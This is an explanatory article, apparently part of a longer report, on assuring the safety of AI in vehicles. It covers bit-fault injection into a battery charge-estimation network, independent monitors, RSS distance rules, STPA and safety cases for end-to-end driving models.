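After scaling, every measurement in the test had a 1 in each of bits 3 to 10, so 24 of the 372 faults, those that fixed these bits at 1, changed nothing. Fixing the same bits at 0 had a large effect.

Bits 11 and 12 depend on the measurement. They are 1 and 0 for a scaled value from 0.5 up to 1, and 0 and 1 for one from 0.25 up to 0.5. The table shows the calculation for two values.

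| Fault | 0.80 becomes | 0.40 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| **Bit 10 fixed at 1** | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| **Bit 11 fixed at 1** | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| **Bit 12 fixed at 1** | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| **Bit 10 fixed at 0** | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| **Bit 3 fixed at 0** | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

The scaled voltage starts near 1 and falls below 0.5 during the discharge. The fault in bit 11 quadruples it only below 0.5, which fits the errors below 44% charge. The scaled temperature stays close to 1 throughout, so only a fault in bit 12 affects it.

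This arithmetic doesn't explain why the temperature errors peak below 32.9% charge, since the fault roughly doubles the temperature throughout the discharge. The network must respond to temperature more strongly when the battery is nearly empty. Skoglund and colleagues say the mechanism is hard to determine without thoroughly understanding the network's inner workings.

By the same arithmetic, a fault that changes an exponent bit from 0 to 1 raises a scaled value between 0.25 and 1 to 1 or more, so a simple range check would catch nearly all of these faults. A fault that changes a bit from 1 to 0 makes the value smaller but leaves it in range, so catching it requires a comparison with another measurement. For example, a scaled voltage of 0.05 would look like the voltage of an almost empty cell, and the network might well underestimate the charge.

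### What the experiment supports

The experiment shows that a single stuck bit in an input can change the estimate substantially, so the car has to check the inputs before relying on the estimate. In *Trustworthy battery state of charge estimation enabled by multi-task deep learning*, Ma, Li and colleagues also name sensor faults as a significant challenge for charge estimators that learn from data.

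It is weaker evidence that the network is fragile. Skoglund told Min that the network was "really not that robust", and Min writes that even minor corruptions threw the output off. But a fault that quadruples the voltage is minor only in that it affects one bit, and Skoglund and colleagues found that large errors in the estimates went with large changes in the data. A network that didn't respond to such a change would be ignoring the voltage, and a conventional lookup table would go wrong too. The researchers did not run a conventional estimator on the same faults, so their results can't show which is more robust.

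The results also don't show how many of the errors were dangerous. The researchers used the absolute deviation and the root mean square error, which count an estimate 20 points too low the same as one 20 points too high, although the first is much worse according to the hazard analysis. The researchers presumably still have the individual estimates, so they could recover the direction of each error without repeating any runs.

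A stuck bit also differs from a stuck sensor. When a voltage sensor freezes, the whole reading stays at, say, 3.7 volts. In the experiment, one bit stayed fixed while the other 63 continued to follow the real measurements, so the experiment represents faults in memory or data transmission better than it represents a frozen sensor. It did not test oscillation, and the researchers plan to study further failures from all three AI concerns. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reports discrepancies between simulated and real failures across the field, so an assessor would want to know which physical faults the injected ones represent.

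The network was also never trained or tested on a charging cycle, although overcharging is the main hazard. Skoglund and colleagues believe the results are illustrative for charging too, and point out that too low an estimate at the end of a drive could matter when charging begins. The general finding that corrupted inputs cause errors plausibly applies to charging, but the specific charge ranges are less likely to carry over because they depend on how voltage and current change during a discharge.

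### The monitor was not part of the test

The researchers conclude that it is critical for the monitor to detect faulty inputs. However, they injected faults only into the network's inputs and left evaluating the monitor's effectiveness to future work. The case therefore provides a reason to have a monitor but no measurement of how well it works.

The network and the monitor both rely on voltage and temperature readings, so a faulty sensor could cause errors in both. This weakness is an inference from the architecture, and Skoglund and colleagues do not discuss it. Suppose the voltage sensor freezes at 3.7 volts during charging while the cell rises past its 4.2-volt limit. The network estimates that the cell is partly charged and the monitor receives a safe voltage reading, so charging continues. The temperature sensor might still reveal the problem, but only after the cell has started to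 overheat.

The experiment does not cover this situation. The researchers corrupted the scaled values, which in a car would probably go only to the network. The monitor is most likely to handle faults of this kind, because it would still receive the correct voltage and could stop charging at 4.2 volts whatever the network's output.

Giving the monitor its own voltage sensor would remove the most obvious shared cause. Designers could also measure something other than voltage. *Smart Sensing Breaks the Accuracy Barrier in Battery State Monitoring* (2025) combines conventional measurements with mechanical, thermal, gas and optical sensors. The extra sensors are meant to make the charge estimate more accurate, but a gas or pressure sensor might also give a monitor a signal that does not depend on the voltage reading.

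Skoglund and colleagues give the monitor only voltage and temperature, while Min adds current. A monitor that reads current could check how fast the estimate changes. A 3 amp-hour cell that supplies 3 amps empties in an hour, so its charge falls by about 0.8 percentage points in the 30 seconds between estimates. If the estimate fell by 10 percentage points in that time, the monitor could reject it even if both values were plausible on their own. The check would miss a constant error that was present from the start.

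### What an assessor would still ask for

On the AI side, the first gap is a requirement to test against. The published case has no limit on how far the estimate may fall below the true charge. An assessor would also ask for:

- data from aged cells, complete battery packs, fast charging and the car's own sensors, which are probably less accurate than laboratory equipment;
- data from hot batteries, because Wong and colleagues used only tests at 0, 10 and 25°C;
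- the size and direction of the error for frozen, offset and oscillating inputs;
- a search for the worst inputs, for example with gradient-based methods, which use the network's own mathematics to find small changes that cause large errors;
- a plan for noticing when cells in service no longer resemble those in the training data.

For the monitor, the assessor would start with the ASIL and the time available between the first sign of overcharging and irreversible damage. The assessor would also want:

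- the voltage and temperature limits, with reasons for choosing them;
- results from fault-injection and performance tests, and from tests based on faults seen in the field;
- evidence that one failed sensor, power supply or processor can't disable both the monitor and the network;
- a description of what the car does without an estimate.

The last item is harder than it looks. If the monitor blocks the estimate during charging, the car can stop charging. But on a motorway the driver still needs to know whether the car can reach the next exit, so a simple conventional estimate may have to take over. Skoglund and colleagues list such fallback strategies as future work.

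The assessor would also need a result for the estimator and monitor together. The researchers could run the same 372 faults again with the monitor connected, add faults where a sensor that feeds both freezes, and count the dangerous underestimates that the monitor misses. This would need charging data but little new equipment.

### Follow-up work

The researchers also planned to find out whether training on deliberately corrupted data makes the network more robust. They intended to add their findings on AI to a broader assessment framework that *Enhancing safety assessment of automated driving systems* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2023) introduced.

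Their later work appears to concentrate on automated driving. *Demonstrating a Scenario-Based Safety Assurance Framework in Practice*, by Skoglund, Thorsen and colleagues, addresses the assessment of automated driving systems. Skoglund was due to defend his doctoral thesis, *An Integrated Framework for the Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, on 5 February 2026, according to Mälardalen University's *Public defence, Martin Skoglund* (2026). RISE's *Martin Skoglund* page lists the battery case among his publications, but none of the other titles mentions the battery or its monitor.

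## Systems whose AI no simple monitor can check

The battery monitor can rely on a limit set by the cell's chemistry, 4.2 volts. Skoglund and colleagues considered ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 sufficient for that case because the estimator has no complex sensors. A network that detects pedestrians in camera images has no comparable limit, and nobody can write a few lines of code that determine whether an image contains a pedestrian.

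### A test for whether a simple monitor is possible

Before designers assign a safety requirement to a monitor, they can ask whether logic much simpler than the AI can recognise the hazardous output, using signals that the AI element does not control. A short program that checks the network's own list of objects fails this test because it can't find a pedestrian missing from the list. A second network with its own camera also fails because it isn't simple.

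The answer can differ from one hazardous output to the next, even within one car.

| Hazardous output | Independent signal | Simple logic | Can a simple monitor catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Charge estimate that leads to overcharging** | Cell voltage | Compare with a limit | Yes, if the sensor works |
| **Violent steering by a lane-keeping network** | Steering force | Compare with a limit | Yes |
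| **No braking for a stationary object** | Lidar or radar | Compare distance with stopping distance | Mostly |
| **No braking for a pedestrian about to step off the kerb** | Lidar shows an object beside the road | None that predicts the step | No |
| **Driving on when a police officer signals to stop** | None | None | No |

A lidar can detect an object, but in the last two rows safety also depends on identifying it and predicting what it will do next. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, BMW's account of its level 3 system, gives the example of a requirement to detect pedestrians within 50 metres, with an error of at most 1 metre along the road, and concludes that no current perception system can meet such a requirement with certainty. The difficulty lies in the task, so replacing the network with hand-written code would not remove it.

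*Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) states that a monitor less complex than the main perception channel can detect only a subset of that channel's errors. The researchers concentrated on wrong positions and speeds, but even for these they could not define a universal threshold for a critical error. A one-metre error hardly matters for a car 80 metres ahead but matters a great deal for a cyclist whom the automated vehicle is overtaking with a metre to spare.

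### An independent sensor channel

Bansal and colleagues built a monitor for the third row of the table. A conventional lidar program checks for obstacles beside an end-to-end driving model, and the car brakes to a stop if the model has missed one. The program is certain to detect an obstacle at distance *x* if the obstacle's height *y* satisfies

*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*,

where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the program. Suppose *k* is 0.01 and *b* is 0.2 metres. An obstacle 50 centimetres tall is then certain to be detectable from 30 metres. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared can stop in that distance from about 79 km/h, before any allowance for delays. The guarantee therefore comes with a speed limit, and a person lying in the road may be too low for it.

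The guarantee also assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are stationary or moving away, so it does not cover a pedestrian who walks into the road.

The researchers tested the design in the CARLA simulator, with ten runs for each arrangement. They made the driving model fail to respond to an obstacle by replaying commands it had produced on an empty road. The car hit an obstacle in its own lane in every run without the monitor and in none with it. But when the obstacle stood harmlessly in the next lane, the monitor stopped the car in nine of the ten runs.

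Giving the monitor the driving model's estimate of the lane markings raised the number of completed runs from one to seven. Bansal and colleagues argue that this does not weaken the guarantee, because lane detection does not depend on obstacle detection and the car needs correct lane estimates anyway. But the same model detects both lanes and obstacles from the same sensor inputs, so glare could plausibly corrupt both estimates, and the proof does not cover that case.

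### Limits on speed and distance

Another substitute is to check the car's driving decisions against rules based on physics. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed such rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). The rules are meant to ensure that the car never causes a crash, but they cannot guarantee that it will never be in one, since a car boxed in on all sides can do nothing if another car swerves into it.

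For a car following another, RSS sets a minimum gap:

*d* = *v*<sub>r</sub>*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*<sub>r</sub> + *aρ*)² ÷ 2*b*<sub>min</sub> − *v*<sub>f</sub>² ÷ 2*b*<sub>max</sub>,

or zero if the result is negative. Here *v*<sub>r</sub> and *v*<sub>f</sub> are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and *ρ* is the rear car's response time. The formula pessimistically assumes that the rear car accelerates at *a* during the response time and then brakes at only *b*<sub>min</sub>, while the front car brakes at *b*<sub>max</sub>.

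Suppose both cars travel at 25 metres per second, the response time is half a second, *a* is 2 metres per second squared, *b*<sub>min</sub> is 4 and *b*<sub>max</sub> is 8. The minimum gap is 12.5 + 0.25 + 84.5 − 39.1, or about 58 metres. If the front car could brake at 10 metres per second squared, the gap would grow to 66 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to help choose these values.

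A short program can check this formula. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover to show that the rules prevent collisions in the direction of travel. However, the program gets the gap and the front car's speed from the perception network. If the network reports a gap of 60 metres when the true gap is 45, the program does not detect the error.

*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) makes a reasonable case that RSS still helps with perception. If every road user stays within the assumed worst case and nothing else in the vehicle fails, only sensing failures can lead to an accident. Engineers can then focus on the sensing errors that would make the car break a rule. Someone still has to show that those errors are rare, and *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) calls on the industry to find a comparable solution for perception.

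Mobileye addresses this by using at least two independent sensing subsystems for every object. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set a target of one fatality in 10⁹ hours, which would take about 30 billion miles of driving to demonstrate directly. They calculate that their approach needs only about 10⁵ hours of recorded data. This reduction depends on the subsystems being independent, but heavy rain can degrade a camera and a lidar at the same time.

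### A second model, a narrower domain or a human

A second trained model can check for pedestrians, which no simple program can do. But like any learned monitor, it needs its own AI-specific evidence, and it may miss the same pedestrians as the first model.

Narrowing the ODD makes the task easier without adding a monitor. BMW's level 3 system operates in motorway traffic jams, where pedestrians are rare, although a driver may get out of a broken-down car. The system is limited to 60 km/h, and a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 17 metres to stop from that speed, compared with 81 metres from 130 km/h. But the car must also recognise when it has left the ODD, which can itself depend on a neural network. In the hands-off driving feature that Abbaspour and colleagues analysed, an AI perception component made this judgement.

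A human supervisor is the most effective substitute at level 2, where the driver must keep watching the road. In the lane-keeping example from BMW's framework, a driver cannot correct an extreme steering movement in time, so a conventional limiter developed to ASIL D prevents it. The driver can correct a gentle drift, so one drift out of the lane every 1,000 hours might be acceptable. About 3,000 hours without a failure would demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence.

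The arrangement stops working at level 3, because the driver may look away. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (ISO/TS 5083, 2025) defines the person in a level 3 car as someone who responds to requests to intervene and to evident failures. A network that misses a pedestrian with high confidence produces no request and no evident failure. At level 4 the person is a passenger with no role in driving.

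### End-to-end driving models

The substitutes described so far keep perception as a separate part with its own requirements. An end-to-end driving model combines perception and planning in a network that turns sensor data into a planned path or into steering and braking commands. According to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), most current models still produce intermediate results, such as a map of occupied space. They are end-to-end because developers train these intermediate stages together for the final driving task.

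This causes trouble for a safety case that assigns requirements to parts. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) points out that ISO 26262 allocates requirements to components whose failure modes engineers can list. In a modular car, engineers can require the detector to find 95% of stop signs and the planner to stop for every sign it receives. In an end-to-end model, the planning layers may use thousands of internal values that never appear in the list of detected signs, so the car can drive past a sign even when the list is correct. Guan and colleagues warn that correct intermediate results do not guarantee a safe action, and that failures are hard to localise when developers optimise the whole system jointly.

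Using an end-to-end model also limits what a monitor can do after it finds a problem. Bansal and colleagues wanted their monitor to send the obstacle's position back to the driving model so the model could plan around it. Their end-to-end model had no input for such a constraint, so they tested the idea with a different planner, which completed 29 of 39 runs.

Engineers can still put requirements on the final output. *Testing Between the Test Cases* does this for a steering network in poor visibility. The method takes a range of possible images, such as one road scene with every level of haze up to a limit, and calculates a range that the steering command cannot leave, even at haze levels that nobody tested. But this range applies only to the scenes that the engineers chose, and a narrow range is useful only if the steering was already correct. Guan and colleagues describe formal verification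 of complete end-to-end driving models as much less developed than benchmark testing.

Runtime safeguards offer partial protection. *Argus* (2025) presents one that takes over from an end-to-end driving model when it detects a hazard. In tests with three models, it prevented 64% of safety violations. Making such a safeguard stricter can cause the car to freeze or brake abruptly, so Guan and colleagues want researchers to report what triggers a safeguard, how often it intervenes and how it affects the car's progress.

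### The classical stack in the Mercedes-Benz CLA

NVIDIA announced in January 2026 that its DRIVE AV software would power driver assistance in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, including driving from address to address in cities. An end-to-end AI stack does the core driving, and a "parallel classical safety stack" adds redundancy and guardrails. Kani, NVIDIA's vice president of automotive, writes in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* that the redundancy covers sensing, planning and execution.

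A classical stack that does its own sensing and planning is much more complex than a simple monitor. It may catch more errors, but its developers have more to prove. If its perception uses trained networks, those networks are AI elements too, even if the stack is called classical.

Outside organisations have examined parts of the car and its software, according to Kani:

- Euro NCAP, Europe's independent crash-safety programme, gave the CLA its highest overall score of 2025. The tests cover crash protection and functions such as emergency braking and lane keeping.
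- The inspection company TÜV SÜD certified NVIDIA's cybersecurity engineering process.
- Another inspection company, TÜV Rheinland, assessed DRIVE AV against United Nations safety requirements for complex electronic systems, and NVIDIA passed.

Kani adds that the underlying operating system conforms to ASIL D. None of these achievements shows how many of the end-to-end stack's dangerous decisions the classical stack would correct. A safety case that relied on the classical stack would need that figure. It would also need an explanation of what the car does when the two stacks disagree, which NVIDIA's announcements do not give.

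The CLA's system is at level 2, so the driver remains responsible for noticing errors that both stacks miss. A good safety record in the CLA would therefore be evidence about the car and driver together, rather than the car alone. This distinction will matter more for the level 4 Mercedes-Benz S-Class, which is meant for robotaxi and chauffeured services. eeNews Europe reports the same pair of stacks for that car.

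### Arguing safety for the whole vehicle

If developers cannot divide the driving model into parts, they can divide the safety argument instead. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues do this for end-to-end AI in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025). Most of them work at the University of Warwick, and one works at Wayve, which develops such systems. They consider it difficult to justify end-to-end driving by standards alone, because it lacks validated standards.

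Their argument has three branches, for requirements, testing and the period after release. These contain 15 stages of work, such as test planning and incident handling. For each stage, the developers make claims about six factors: people, tools, methods, materials such as datasets, the organisation's environment, and measurement. That gives up to 90 sets of claims.

This structure makes it hard to forget an activity, and it works even if the car contains one large network. But a team could support all 90 sets and still have a car that brakes too late for cyclists. The argument also needs strong evidence of how the finished car behaves. Chen and colleagues propose a way to organise such evidence but do not present results.

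ISO/TS 5083 asks for an argument at the same level. It covers automated driving at levels 3 and 4, so it does not apply to the CLA's level 2 system. Its safety case must show that the vehicle has achieved safety for a given driving feature in a given environment. The main steps are:

- define the feature and the criteria for an acceptable risk;
- derive safety requirements, including assumptions about people and services outside the driving system;
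- design the system and verify it against those requirements;
- validate the result, for example by calculating collision rates;
- monitor the vehicles in service, manage changes and deal with crashes.

An annex gives guidance on applying AI safety to automated driving. Chen and colleagues note that the document treats AI algorithms as software components that need their own safety evidence and validation, so an end-to-end model still needs AI-specific work. Developers also have to turn the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into an error rate for the network, a step that ISO/PAS 8800 treats as already done.

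ISO published ISO 5083 in April 2025, and systems already in use or development by then are exempt. ISO registered a revision as a new project on 1 December 2025. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) combines ISO 5083 with UL 4600, an American standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, because ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are insufficient at level 3 and above.

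### When correct parts are unsafe together

Another objection, from critics who take a system-theoretic view, is that accidents can arise from the way parts interact even when every part works. A tree that checks each part against its own requirements can miss such accidents. Flehmig and colleagues cite several proposals to start AI assurance from the whole system for this reason.

Suppose the network in CARLA must keep driving while its lane is clear, and the lidar monitor must stop the car for any object within stopping distance. If a van is standing in the next lane, the network drives on and the monitor brakes, both as required, and the car stops in moving traffic with a lorry close behind. A test for false alarms would not record one, because the van is there. The monitor on American Airlines Flight 903 also did what its designers had specified when it blanked the pilots' displays.

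Engineers use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to look for such cases. They first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. They then draw the system as a set of controllers, including people, with the commands each one gives and the feedback it receives. For each command, they ask when it would be unsafe to give it, withhold it, give it at the wrong time, or apply it for the wrong length of time.

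| The monitor's command to brake | When it is unsafe |
|---|---|
| **Not given** | The network has missed an object that blocks the lane |
| **Given** | The only object is in the next lane, and a lorry follows closely |
| **Given too late** | The car can no longer stop before the object |
| **Applied too long** | The car stays stopped in traffic after its path has cleared |

The second row leads to the safety constraint that the car must not stop in moving traffic unless something blocks its path. Engineers then look for scenarios in which the car could violate it. In this case, the monitor has no lane information, although the network does. The engineers could pass the network's lane markings to the monitor, but the monitor would then depend on the AI. Or they could predict the car's path from the steering angle, which needs no trained model but gives the wrong path just before a lane change.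 Either choice changes the requirements for both the monitor and the network, so neither team can make it alone.

### Combining the two kinds of analysis

Supporters of decomposition can accept this objection and keep their tree. STPA produces constraints, which engineers can allocate to parts like requirements from any other hazard analysis. In the van example, the monitor must ignore objects outside the car's path, the source of the path estimate must meet an accuracy requirement, and the link between them must meet a time limit. Engineers also add a claim to the safety case that the car does not stop without cause in moving traffic. The evidence for this claim comes from complete driving scenarios with parked vehicles and following traffic, which neither part's own tests would include.

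If engineers run STPA before they set the boundary between the AI element and the monitor, they can discover that the monitor needs lane information while they can still add a sensor. Abbaspour and colleagues note that STPA covers both faults and functional insufficiencies, so one analysis can supply requirements for work under both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448.

STPA gives no failure rates, so the safety case still needs tests or a simulation like BMW's to show how often an unsafe command occurs. STPA also depends on the engineers' diagram of the system, and if they leave out the lorry driver, they may not consider what happens behind the car.

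Engineers can treat an end-to-end model as a single controller and analyze its steering and braking commands without needing internal interfaces. They can establish that braking late for a pedestrian is unsafe and trace some cases to a dirty lens or a slow processor. When the cause lies in the network's weights, engineers can use the analysis to identify what developers must test, but the safety case still needs evidence that the network detects pedestrians well enough.
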